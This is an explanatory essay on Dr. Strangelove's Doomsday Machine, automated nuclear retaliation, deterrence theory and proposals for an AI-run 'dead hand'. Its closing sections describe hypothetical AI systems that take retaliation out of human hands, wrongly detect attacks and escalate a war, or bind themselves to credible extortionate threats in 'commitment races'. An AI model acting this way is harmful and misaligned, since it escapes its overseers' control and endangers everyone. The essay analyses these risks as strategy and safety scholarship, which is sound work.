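# The Doomsday Machine in Dr. Strangelove and the debate over automated escalation

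## The film, its Doomsday Machine and where the idea came from

*Dr. Strangelove*, subtitled *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb*, is a 1964 black comedy about a nuclear war that neither the American president nor the Soviet premier wants. Stanley Kubrick directed it and wrote the script with the novelist Peter George and the satirist Terry Southern. The plot centers on the Doomsday Machine, a set of buried Soviet bombs that can kill all human and animal life on Earth. Computers will set off the bombs if anyone attacks the Soviet Union or tries to disarm them. Strategists were arguing about such devices before the film came out. Writers on AI risk have since used the machine to illustrate what can happen when people hand over a decision and cannot take it back. They disagree about whether an automatic threat prevents war better than one a leader must choose to carry out, and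 about whether any government would build such a machine.

### How the war starts

General Jack D. Ripper, who commands an American bomber base, decides to start a war because he believes that communists are fluoridating the water to corrupt American bodies. Only President Merkin Muffley may order the use of nuclear weapons, except that Plan R lets a lower commander order retaliation if a surprise attack has broken the chain of command. Strategists use the term "predelegation" for giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Ripper pretends that such an attack has happened and sends the order to 34 B-52 bombers, which are already in the air for an exercise.

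The bombers are waiting at their "failsafe points", and once the crews fly past them, they need no second order to continue. Each crew also switches its radios to the CRM 114, a device that blocks any message without the correct three-letter prefix. Only Ripper knows the prefix. General Buck Turgidson, who briefs the president, says there are seventeen thousand combinations (26 × 26 × 26 is 17,576) and that transmitting them all would take two and a half days, but the bombers will be inside Soviet radar cover in about eighteen minutes.

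Ripper has sealed the base and warned his troops that the enemy may come in American uniform, so they fire on the soldiers Muffley sends. When the base falls, Ripper worries aloud that he might give up the code under torture, then shoots himself. His British executive officer, Group Captain Mandrake, works out the prefix, OPE, from Ripper's doodles of "Peace on Earth" and "Purity of Essence". Thirty bombers acknowledge the recall. The other four appear to be lost, but one has survived a Soviet missile that wrecked its radios, including the CRM 114.

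Muffley has already told the Soviet premier, Dimitri Kissov, where that plane is heading, and he advises Kissov to concentrate his defenses on those two sectors. But the plane is leaking fuel, so its crew can no longer reach the planned target and picks a nearer one. The pilot, Major Kong, repairs the jammed bomb doors by hand and rides the bomb down. Its explosion sets off the Doomsday Machine.

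A person, Ripper, starts this war, and Brians notes in *Nuclear Holocausts* that it isn't the scientist of the title. Oddly, nearly all the obstacles to stopping it were meant as precautions. Turgidson reminds Muffley that Muffley himself approved Plan R, after a senator complained that the American deterrent lacked credibility. The plan was meant to show the Soviets that killing the president would not spare them. The CRM 114 keeps an enemy from broadcasting false orders, and sealing a base on high alert is standard procedure. In the teaching guide *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*, Lindley (2009) observes that delegated authority and protection against fake messages each look sensible alone, but together make Ripper's order almost impossible to reverse. Until the missile hits Kong's plane, all the equipment works as it should. Only the screening of officers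 has failed, and Turgidson thinks it unfair to condemn that programme "because of a single slip up".

### What the machine is

The Soviet ambassador, Alexei de Sadeski, and Dr. Strangelove, the former German who directs American weapons research, each explain part of how the machine works. De Sadeski says that exploding fifty hydrogen bombs of about a hundred megatons each, jacketed with "cobalt thorium G", would surround the Earth with a radioactive cloud for 93 years and leave the surface as dead as the moon within ten months. Cobalt thorium G is fictional. A real cobalt bomb would produce the isotope cobalt-60, which has a half-life of a little over five years. De Sadeski also gives 93 years as the half-life of cobalt thorium G, so half the radioactivity would remain when he says the cloud would be gone.

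Strangelove explains that bombs nobody has to deliver can be of any size, so the builder buries them and connects them to "a gigantic complex of computers". A program in a "tape memory bank" contains the "specific and clearly defined set of circumstances" for detonation, but he never lists them. *Stanley Kubrick's doomsday machine*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a bomb that explodes when it detects incoming missiles, but that does not fit the plot. The machine does not go off when Soviet defences track the American bombers and shoot down three of them, only when a nuclear bomb explodes on Soviet soil. Muffley asks Kissov by telephone whether a single plane's attack would be enough, and the answer is plainly yes. Lindley objects that no sensible designer would set the threshold so low.

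The Soviets cannot switch the machine off, because any attempt to "untrigger" it also sets it off. When Muffley asks how a device can be both automatic and impossible to stop, Strangelove replies that this "is not only possible, it is essential".

De Sadeski says the Soviets built the machine partly because it cost a small fraction of a year's defence spending, but the deciding factor was a *New York Times* report that the Americans were working on something similar, which raised fears of a "doomsday gap". Strangelove had in fact commissioned a study from the "Bland Corporation", a joke about the RAND Corporation, the think tank where much American nuclear strategy took shape. He had concluded that the device was not a practical deterrent. De Sadeski explains that Premier Kissov, who "loves surprises", had planned to announce the machine at the Party Congress the following Monday.

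### Why anyone would want one

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side fear the response. Strangelove defines it similarly, as "the art of producing in the mind of the enemy" a "fear to attack". An earlier exchange shows why deterrence is difficult. Muffley asks whether Kissov is threatening to explode the device if the bombers get through, and de Sadeski says no: "It is not a thing a sane man would do."

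The Doomsday Machine is meant to solve the problem of credibility, which is how likely the other side thinks it is that a threat will be carried out. Once bombs have fallen on the Soviet Union, its premier gains nothing by killing everyone who is left. An enemy who sees this may doubt that he would do it, and then the threat deters less. Lindley writes that a country in this position can either make retaliation automatic or introduce enough uncertainty and loss of control that an attacker dare not count on restraint. The Doomsday Machine makes retaliation automatic. Plan R is a version of the second approach, because an attacker cannot be sure which commander might fire. Both governments in the film have therefore given up some control over their own weapons to make their threats more credible.

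Strategists would call the machine a commitment device, an arrangement that stops its maker from backing down later, or penalises them for doing so. By the end Kissov is close to hysterics on the telephone and can only try to shoot down the plane. Strangelove finds this loss of control attractive because a process that "rules out human meddling" makes the threat "completely credible, and convincing".

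The machine can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it, and Strangelove is exasperated that the Soviets kept it secret. Ripper's scheme depends on that secrecy. He expects the president, unable to recall the wing, to send the rest of the bombers after it and win. If the Americans had known about the machine, sending the other bombers would have been suicidal and his scheme pointless, though Ripper, who believes fluoridation is a Communist plot, might not have been deterred.

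Turgidson argues Ripper's case in the War Room. He says an unofficial study found that an all-out surprise attack would destroy ninety per cent of Soviet nuclear forces, so the president can choose between twenty million dead and a hundred and fifty million. His reasoning holds only if Soviet weapons are easy to destroy before launch. The plan makes no sense against a country with second-strike capability, meaning one whose forces can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate.

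The economist Thomas Schelling thought that forces that could survive a first strike also protected against war by mistake. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) argued that wars are caused by decisions rather than accidents, and that the dangerous decisions are those leaders make in a hurry because they fear losing their weapons if they wait. A government sure that its forces will survive can take a few minutes to check an alarm, and its opponent, knowing this, can be calmer too. Like a second-strike force, the Doomsday Machine ensures that no first strike can prevent retaliation, but it leaves nobody able to wait and check.

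### From *Red Alert* to a comedy

The bomb goes back to the physicist Leo Szilard. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) says he described a cobalt bomb on American radio in 1950, made of one or more hydrogen bombs in a cobalt jacket and able to spread fallout across the whole planet. Peter George, a Royal Air Force officer, put a device of this kind into *Red Alert*, a thriller he published in 1958 under the name Peter Bryant. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, analysed doomsday machines in print two years later.

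Much of the film's plot is already in the novel, including the general, the bomber wing, the recall code found in the general's doodles and the one plane that cannot be reached. The novel's tone is serious, and its general, Quinten, argues well. Soviet long-range missiles are about to become operational, and he wants to strike while America can still win. Critics disagree about his state of mind. *The Biography of the Film*, a thesis chapter on the production, calls him mentally unstable, while Allen (2017), in *The Reader on Red Alert*, finds him physically sick but sane.

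In *Red Alert*, unlike in Kubrick's film, the Soviet premier chooses whether to set off the doomsday device, and the device deters a full American attack. It lies under the Ural Mountains, and the suspense near the end is about whether the premier will be mad enough to use it. The American president also knows that it exists. *The Biography of the Film* recounts that when his generals urge him to follow Quinten's bombers with a full attack, he tells them about the device and refuses.

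The novel does include automatic retaliation, but as a hope. After the last bomber has come down short of its target, the Soviet ambassador looks forward to a time when both sides have missiles that "will automatically retaliate" and war becomes "profitless". The film historian Peter Krämer reads this as a happy ending and argues that Kubrick turned the book's solution into the biggest problem of all. Allen disputes that the ending is happy, because the characters have survived partly by luck and nothing in the story guarantees that the next leaders will be as capable. Even on Allen's reading, George's characters trust the kind of mechanism that destroys the world in the film.

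In his first letter to George, Kubrick asked why the Russians would have kept a Doomsday Machine secret, according to *Reconstructing Strangelove*, Hunt's (2017) review of Mick Broderick's study of the production. Strangelove asks the same question in an outburst in the script, and the only answer he gets is the joke about the premier's surprise.

Strategists helped shape the film from the start. Schelling's article, which first appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called *Red Alert* "one of the niftiest little analyses" of how a war might begin. Kubrick saw the article when the London *Observer* reprinted it, and contacted George. The two then spent an afternoon and evening with Schelling and two fellow theorists, Morton Halperin and William Kaufmann, according to Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005). Missiles were replacing bombers by then, but the group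 could not make the story work with missiles because, as Schelling later told Lindley, they fly too fast to leave time for scenes in the War Room. Even with bombers, the group found it hard to start a war, and Schelling recalled that they concluded the plot needed "somebody crazy in the Air Force". Ripper is mad partly because professional strategists could find no more likely way for the war to begin.

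Kubrick had planned a straight thriller. He and his producer, James B. Harris, worked on a draft titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror* and stayed up late laughing at it, according to Moving Image Source's *Doctor's Orders*. A well-known RAND strategic paper with the same title warned that deterrence was far harder to maintain than talk of an atomic stalemate suggested. Kubrick had reached a similar view. He told his biographer that weakness might invite a first strike, strength might provoke one, and secrecy made a balance between them almost impossible to keep. The scenes he developed from this idea kept turning out absurd, and he eventually decided to leave them that way. He called the result a "nightmare comedy", according to TCM's *The Big Idea Behind DR. STRANGELOVE*.

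Kubrick brought in Southern to sharpen the satire. How much Southern wrote is still disputed. Kubrick later played down Southern's part, and *The Biography of the Film* says that most scholars credit him with more than Kubrick did. Broderick, whom Allen quotes, went through the three writers' archives and concluded that critics had overrated Southern's share of the script at George's expense. This archival research is probably the best evidence available on who wrote how much, though it can't settle who made the film funny.

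Later in 1964, Columbia Pictures released a second film about an unstoppable American bomber attack, Sidney Lumet's *Fail Safe*. The novel it was based on was so like *Red Alert* that George and Kubrick sued, and the parties settled out of court. *Fail Safe* is a grave drama in which a technical malfunction, rather than a general like Ripper, sends the bombers. The crews have been trained to ignore voices on the radio, and they disregard even their own families' pleas to turn back. After Moscow is destroyed, the president has New York bombed to convince the Soviets that the attack was a mistake. The essay *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)* describes both films as attacks on technology, with Lumet's aimed at computers too fast for people to check. Better equipment might have saved Moscow, but a more reliable Doomsday Machine would still have gone off, because in Kubrick's film a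 man starts the attack and the computers that finish it are working properly.

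## The argument that an automatic threat deters best

Strangelove's argument for automatic retaliation starts from the credibility problem, that an attacker may doubt any leader would carry out a suicidal threat. Promising to retaliate does little good, because the leader can break the promise after an attack. Strangelove therefore gives the decision to a computer that retaliates automatically, and he reasons that an enemy who knows this will not attack. If the threat works, the bombs never explode, so their destructiveness hardly seems to matter.

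According to The India Forum (2025), this reasoning quite likely drew on Schelling's work. Two years after the film came out, Schelling examined much the same idea in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, and was more careful about when it would work.

### Tying one's own hands

Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted that the United States would fire its missiles to defend France. The United States had the same weapons in both cases, but people were less sure it would use them for France. Schelling illustrated the point with Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies London's anarchists walks safely past the police with nitroglycerin in his jacket and a hand on the detonator. The chemist explains that the explosive protects him only because the police believe he would set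 it off.

A government can't easily acquire a fanatic's reputation, so Schelling looked for other ways to make a threat believable. One is to give up the option of backing down, which strategists call tying hands. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and the enemy has to plan for that. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) takes the best-known example from Schelling, a game of chicken in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, which forces the other driver to swerve, but only if the other driver sees it happen.

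Schelling applied the same reasoning to threats that would ruin both sides. He wrote that if the United States could arrange things so that it had to carry out such a threat, the arrangement would not even be crazy, provided the Soviets understood the consequences and "would have control over themselves". In the film, the Soviets make the threat, and both conditions fail because the Americans don't know about the machine and their government has lost control of one of its generals.

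Schelling also doubted that a government could get anyone to believe in such an arrangement. The Soviets would expect the Americans to reconsider at the last moment and give them "one more chance". A leader can easily claim that a threat is automatic. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the United States sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling allowed that this performance might intimidate somebody, but thought that a country spending 50 billion dollars a year on defence should not depend on a ritual. Some French commentators proposed a more binding method, a legal arrangement that would put France's nuclear force beyond civilian control. A machine would be more binding still, because it leaves no official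 who might relent.

### How much belief deterrence needs

An example with invented numbers shows when a machine would change an attacker's mind. Suppose the attacker gains 10 if the attack goes unanswered and loses 1,000 if the victim retaliates. Let *p* be the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it. The attack is then worth

10 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 10 − 1,010*p*

to the attacker, on average. This falls to zero when *p* is 10/1,010, or about 1%. Below that the attack looks worthwhile, and above it the attacker does better to stay at home.

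Now suppose the defender builds a Doomsday Machine and keeps it secret. The machine is as dangerous as one that has been announced, but it has no deterrent effect because the attacker doesn't know about it. The real chance of retaliation becomes 100%, while the attacker still puts it at, say, 0.5%. The attack appears to be worth about 5, so the attacker goes ahead and loses 1,000.

If the attacker already puts the chance of retaliation at 2%, the attack is worth about minus 10 and will not happen. Announcing a machine would lower that value to minus 1,000 but would not change the attacker's decision. The machine adds deterrence only where the believed chance is below the threshold and the announcement raises it above. That is more likely when the attacker wants the prize badly, since someone who stood to gain 100 would attack unless *p* exceeded 9%. It is also more likely when the threat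 was hard to believe to begin with, as with the American promise to fight for France.

In Princeton University's *Guide to Strategies in Dr. Strangelove* (2004), notes for a game theory course, the economist Avinash Dixit argues that the Soviets should have announced the machine as soon as it worked and invited American officials to inspect it. The inspection matters because a government can announce a machine it doesn't have. Dixit points out that a country could build the computers for show and leave out the bombs, and that this might deter very well until a reporter found out and cast doubt on the country's real weapons too. In the example, a convincing fake deters exactly as well as a real machine, because the attacker's calculation depends only on how likely the attacker believes retaliation to be. An honest builder would therefore have to prove to the inspectors, among other things,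 that nobody had kept a hidden off switch.

Even a perfectly advertised machine might not have stopped Ripper. Dixit reasons that if Ripper truly cared about the purity of American bodily fluids, he would not have wanted radioactivity to kill Americans. But if the obsession was a symptom of some psychosis, nobody can say what he would have done. The arithmetic depends on an attacker who compares 10 with 1,000 and acts on the result. President Muffley would have done so, but he never wanted to attack.

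### Leaving something to chance

The attacker in the example gives up at about 1%, so a defender doesn't need certain retaliation. Schelling built an alternative on this idea in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance," a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued as Schelling 1980). A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still do things that make one more likely to start by accident or in confusion, and the opponent may give way to end the danger. Strategists call this brinkmanship. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, model the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 this way, as a game of chicken that unfolds over time.

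In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell Schelling's illustration of two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump, the other has little reason to believe it, because the jump would kill them both. But if the first climber moves toward the edge and takes one foot off the rock, a fatal slip becomes much more likely, and the second may give in.

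The machine and the climber solve the same problem, but the machine is far more dangerous if deterrence fails. In the example, a crisis with a 2% risk of nuclear war would be enough to deter the attacker. If the attacker misjudged and went ahead anyway, both sides would have a 98% chance of surviving, while the Doomsday Machine would leave them none. Dixit considers a machine with chance built in, like Russian roulette, but suspects that the public and even the opposing generals might find it too hard to understand. The other obvious repairs have drawbacks too. A machine that ignored small attacks would invite "salami tactics", a series of attacks each too small to trigger it, and a human override would remove the automatic response that made the threat believable.

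Schelling also imagined a device with chance built in. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, describes this "little black box", which would start a war between the two sides if a certain combination came up on any given day, and would keep running until the opponent met its owner's demands. Johnson concludes that the risks outweigh any bargaining advantage, but first gives the case for the box. The more automatic it is, the less an enemy gains by prolonging the crisis to test its owner's nerve. Backing down may also be less humiliating when the danger is outside both leaders' control, because the crisis is then less of a contest of wills.

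Ordinary nuclear forces may already leave enough to chance. During the Cuban crisis President Kennedy declared that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". Schelling thought this clashed with Kennedy's policy of proportionate responses. But he added that if Kennedy had promised moderation instead, a single missile from Cuba could still have set off all-out war, because even a responsible government can't guarantee how it will behave in every circumstance. If Soviet leaders agreed, they were in the position of the attacker who already believes in a 2% chance. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for Strangelove's argument, at least where the threat is to answer a nuclear attack on one's own country.

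### Testing automated threats on the British

Arguments like these are hard to test because no state has openly used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments. In their scenario, Russia under Vladimir Putin invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

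Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and that a computer would have the final say. To measure the threat's credibility, the researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. To measure whether the threat works, they asked whether Britain should help to cross it.

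Study 1 surveyed 800 British adults in September 2023. Automation raised respondents' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also made them more cautious, with 20% strongly opposed to crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. Even so, 42% to 47% supported crossing it.

Study 2, with about 1,060 adults in February 2024, dropped the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The automated threat was still more credible. Its effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

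Members of Parliament responded differently. In October 2024, 117 MPs each read both versions, in random order. They were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, yet they put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at about 39% in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate with a computer involved, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that a frightening new machine would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither is quite Strangelove's, since he expected automation to deter by making the threat more believable.

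The public also thought an automated system was more likely to fire by mistake, by more than 13 points in Study 1. MPs' answers showed no significant difference. Fear of accidents might discourage a government from building such a system, but in brinkmanship it could help the side making the threat. The public may have been frightened partly because the computer could malfunction. That risk is closer to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance than to the reliable machine Strangelove describes.

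Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order and that the automated system was switched on. (In the other version, intelligence had confirmed the order.) Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether the system exists could weaken the effect. They suggest that a government could reduce this doubt by demonstrating the system, or by making public and private statements that would be damaging to go back on. Still, the experiment skips the hardest step in Schelling's account, which is getting the other side to believe that nobody can intervene. It tests a machine that the enemy knows about, so it doesn't show that the Soviets' secret machine could deter an attack.

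The threat also supported an invasion, whereas the film's was meant to prevent an attack. Many scholars think nuclear threats work poorly for conquest because nobody believes a government would risk destruction to keep what it had seized. Automation can add more credibility to such a threat than to one made in defence of the homeland, where an attacker already expects retaliation. The results are therefore better evidence that an aggressor might be tempted to automate its threats than that a Doomsday Machine would keep the peace.

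Schwartz and Horowitz's earlier version also includes a third group, which read a vaguer threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. People who read the automated threat saw Russia as more dangerous than this group did, and they were more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Their answers to these questions did not differ significantly from those of people who read the explicit threat with Putin in control. An aggressor willing to make open nuclear threats might therefore face little extra backlash for automating them, although opinion may already have been too hostile to Russia for a further change to show.

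In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This simplifies their results, since Study 2 clearly showed only the effect on credibility and the MPs' responses only the effect on willingness to back down. They insist that their findings are no reason to build such systems. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter on the logic of giving a computer the power to carry out a commitment, but Reiter has found that states usually avoid tying their hands.

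### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), proposed considering something like the Doomsday Machine. Their title, *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, uses the nickname of Perimeter, the Soviet system meant to secure retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership. They made the case even though they expected comparisons with *Dr. Strangelove*.

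Lowther and McGiffin worried that a president could run out of time to confirm an attack, choose a response and get the order out. In the 1950s Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six. They suggested that the president might instead approve responses in advance and leave an AI system to detect an attack, pick the appropriate response and direct the forces. They stressed that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would assess the incoming threat itself. It could also fire before anything had exploded, whereas the film's machine is triggered by a bomb going off on Soviet soil.

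Lowther and McGiffin's argument differs from Strangelove's. In the Princeton University notes, Dixit separates the will to retaliate from the ability to, and observes that people often call both "credibility". Strangelove's machine is for a premier who could retaliate but wouldn't want to. Lowther and McGiffin mostly worry about a president who wants to retaliate but can't do it in time, which is closer to the problem Plan R was supposed to solve.

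A president who can't respond within six minutes can respond later if enough weapons survive. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, co-author of the survey experiments, made this point to Field (2019) for *Strangelove redux*, a report on the proposal. He thought the United States was unlikely to build such a system because its second-strike capability lets it absorb a loss of warning time. Lowther and McGiffin's other options had included a stronger second-strike force, attacking first on intelligence of an imminent strike, and placing American missiles close enough to adversaries to put them under the same time pressure. They objected to relying on a second strike because many Americans, and perhaps the leadership, would already be dead.

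Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, answered the critics by questioning whether the command system itself would survive. Submarines at sea are little use as a deterrent if no order can reach them. This is a fair reply to anyone who counts only surviving warheads, but it is at least as good an argument for sturdier communications as for an AI with authority to launch. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, likewise thought that the problem might be real but that this was the wrong solution.

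Horowitz also objected that a warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because developers usually train such algorithms on large numbers of real examples and no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. Lowther and McGiffin had already conceded part of this, writing that a program can master the board game Go by playing it over and over, but that nuclear conflict offers no such practice. Lowther replied that critics hold AI to a standard of perfection that humans don't meet, and that the limits of 2019 might not last ten years. AI has improved enormously since then, but there is still no record of real attacks to check it against. The consequences of a wrong answer are a separate and larger objection.

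The two men returned to the idea in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, the online magazine that had carried the original article. Their case is hard to make for the United States, though, because it has so many weapons that could survive an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* links dangerous uses of AI to a lack of confidence in second-strike forces: the surer a state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to hand escalation to machines. An automatic threat would add most to deterrence where one surprise attack might destroy both a government's small arsenal and the only people able to order a reply.

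## The argument that a threat nobody can stop is too dangerous to make

The RAND strategist Herman Kahn agreed that a machine that retaliates automatically would deter an attack better than anything else, but he still rejected it. He gave his reasons in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), and Air Force Magazine later reprinted abridged versions of the main passages as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

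### Kahn's three machines

Kahn imagined spending $10 billion on a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. It might sit thousands of feet underground, out of an enemy's reach, connected to a computer that monitors hundreds of sensors across the United States. The computer would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. (In the film, one bomb is enough, so a threshold of five would have saved the world.) Kahn wrote that, barring such things as coding errors, this device would seem to be the "ideal" way to deter a direct attack.

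The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine is meant to deter lesser offences too, including small acts of aggression against other countries. The Americans keep its computer informed about world affairs and publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union may not do. If the computer detects a violation, it blows up the world. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine, and both sides to race to publish their codes first. The two codes could hardly be compatible, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine.

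Kahn's third device, the Homicide Pact Machine, destroys only the two enemies, each automatically killing the other if deterrence fails. He thought it had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form. Its major advantage was that policy-makers would rather die by the enemy's weapons than by their own. Kahn found that preference dangerous because some people no longer thought it bizarre.

In the book, Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine fails the last requirement. If deterrence breaks down, he wrote, it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Replacing the computer with a reliable switch for leaders would not satisfy him either, because he doubted that the United States or NATO would spend billions to give a few individuals power over every life on Earth.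 He thought most decision-makers would rather come close to surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy the machine.

Kahn thought that neither superpower would build the machine, mainly because both were "status quo powers" with too much to lose. That reason offers little reassurance about a government that wants to overturn the status quo, like the invader in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments.

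Many people nevertheless took Kahn for the machine's advocate. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague at RAND, writes that Kubrick borrowed the name and the concept from Kahn after discussing it with him. General Turgidson's talk of "regrettable, but nevertheless, distinguishable" postwar environments also echoes a table in Kahn's book. About five years after the book came out, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books introduced Kahn as Dr. Strangelove and "Our Lord of the Doomsday Machine". But Strangelove's verdict in the film is close to Kahn's own, since Strangelove's Bland Corporation study had found the device impractical. He explains how well it ought to work, with obvious pleasure, only after learning that the Soviets have built one.

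### The price of a mistake

Avinash Dixit objects that the Doomsday Machine is too large a threat given the risk of error, though the size of a threat would hardly matter if the threat always worked.

Some invented numbers show how much a small risk of error matters. Suppose that without the machine there is a 1% chance each year of a nuclear attack, leading to a war that kills a fraction *f* of humanity. The machine cuts the chance of attack to 0.2% but adds a 0.1% chance of going off falsely, and it kills everyone in either case. The expected share of humanity killed each year is then

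without the machine: 0.01 × *f*

with the machine: 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003

The machine lowers expected deaths only if *f* is greater than 0.3, that is, if an ordinary nuclear war would kill more than 30% of people, or roughly two and a half billion. Even if the machine never went off falsely, an ordinary war would have to kill more than 20%, because the few attacks the machine failed to deter, such as Ripper's, would now kill everybody.

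The risks also accumulate. Over 30 years, the chance of a false trigger is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%, and the chance of extinction from either cause is close to 9%. Without the machine, the chance of at least one nuclear war over the same period is about 26%, so someone who cared only about preventing war might still choose the machine. Someone who also cared about future generations would set the bar well above 30%, because an ordinary war would probably leave survivors, while the machine would leave none.

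The result depends heavily on the starting risk. If ordinary nuclear forces already hold the chance of attack to 0.3% a year, the machine cannot reduce expected deaths, however deadly the war would be. The machine looks best for a country that is easy to attack and expects a war almost as deadly as the machine. Nobody could measure the false-trigger rate with much confidence, because the builders could never run a full test.

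### What a human check can catch

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at an early-warning bunker near Moscow when the system reported an American attack. It showed five intercontinental missiles, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). Prevailing doctrine pointed towards immediate retaliation, but Petrov decided that the alarm was false, and the system had in fact malfunctioned. As Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* explains, he reasoned that a real attack would almost certainly be much larger, because a few missiles would provoke retaliation without doing much damage to Soviet nuclear forces.

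Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so nobody knows whether his decision prevented a launch. The film's machine would not have reacted to the alarm, because it is set off by an explosion rather than a warning. His case is stronger evidence against a system that can fire on warning alone, such as the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed.

The film makes a different case for human control. By the time Kong's bomb falls, both leaders know that the attack is the work of one madman, but they cannot use that knowledge to stop the machine.

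In the example above, a person who caught nine out of ten false triggers would lower the break-even point from 30% to 21%. This calculation assumes the enemy is just as afraid as before, but a human override makes the threat less believable.

People who can stop an automated system don't always do so. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it instead. Strategists call a design in which a person must approve an action a "human in the loop", but approval is no safeguard if the person simply defers to the machine. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis. Chatham House acknowledges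 that AI might also help by analysing sensor data faster, leaving leaders more time to decide.

### Races to commit

Some writers on AI and nuclear weapons refer to the film directly. Field compares its machine with the proposed American dead hand, and Johnson's (2022) *Delegating strategic decision-making to machines* is subtitled "Dr. Strangelove Redux?" It discusses delegating military force in advance and AI tools that might replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. The broader literature on AI risk more often shares the film's logic but takes its examples from history, especially Petrov and the Soviet Perimeter system.

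Researchers who study how AI agents might interact see both benefits and dangers in irrevocable commitments. An agent that could bind itself might promise to erase private information after using it, which no person can reliably do. But the same ability would make threats more believable, and so make extortion easier. If a threat is credible only because no human can intervene, whoever wants to make it has a reason to remove the human. Rules that require human involvement therefore counter the incentive that Strangelove describes.

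Leaders can also lose control when nobody is trying to make a threat. In one scenario from AI-risk writers, officers start by asking AI systems for advice, which turns out to be better than their own. Faster weapons then leave too little time for human decisions, so each side lets its systems retaliate on their own, mainly because it expects the other side to do the same. Eventually a system wrongly detects an attack and strikes back. The other side's systems respond, and the war ends before anyone has worked out how it began. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, meaning that a conflict gets worse without any leader choosing it.

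The usual precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes while trading algorithms reacted to one another. The algorithms made the fall worse, although later research concluded that they did not cause it. The market soon recovered, but destroyed cities would not. The governments in this scenario lose control as a side effect of seeking speed, whereas the Soviets in the film give it up on purpose.

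Kahn's rival criminal codes are an early example of what AI-risk writers now call a commitment race, in which each party hurries to bind itself first so that the other must give way. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applied the idea to agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. If an opponent has already made a binding threat, such an agent will give in if that is now its best option, even if the opponent created the situation by bullying. Each agent can foresee this, so it wants to commit first, perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to demand. If both commit to incompatible demands, neither can give way, like two drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

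*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that a superintelligent AI could escape a commitment race by settling its own commitment before it simulated the other side. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from causing a disaster.

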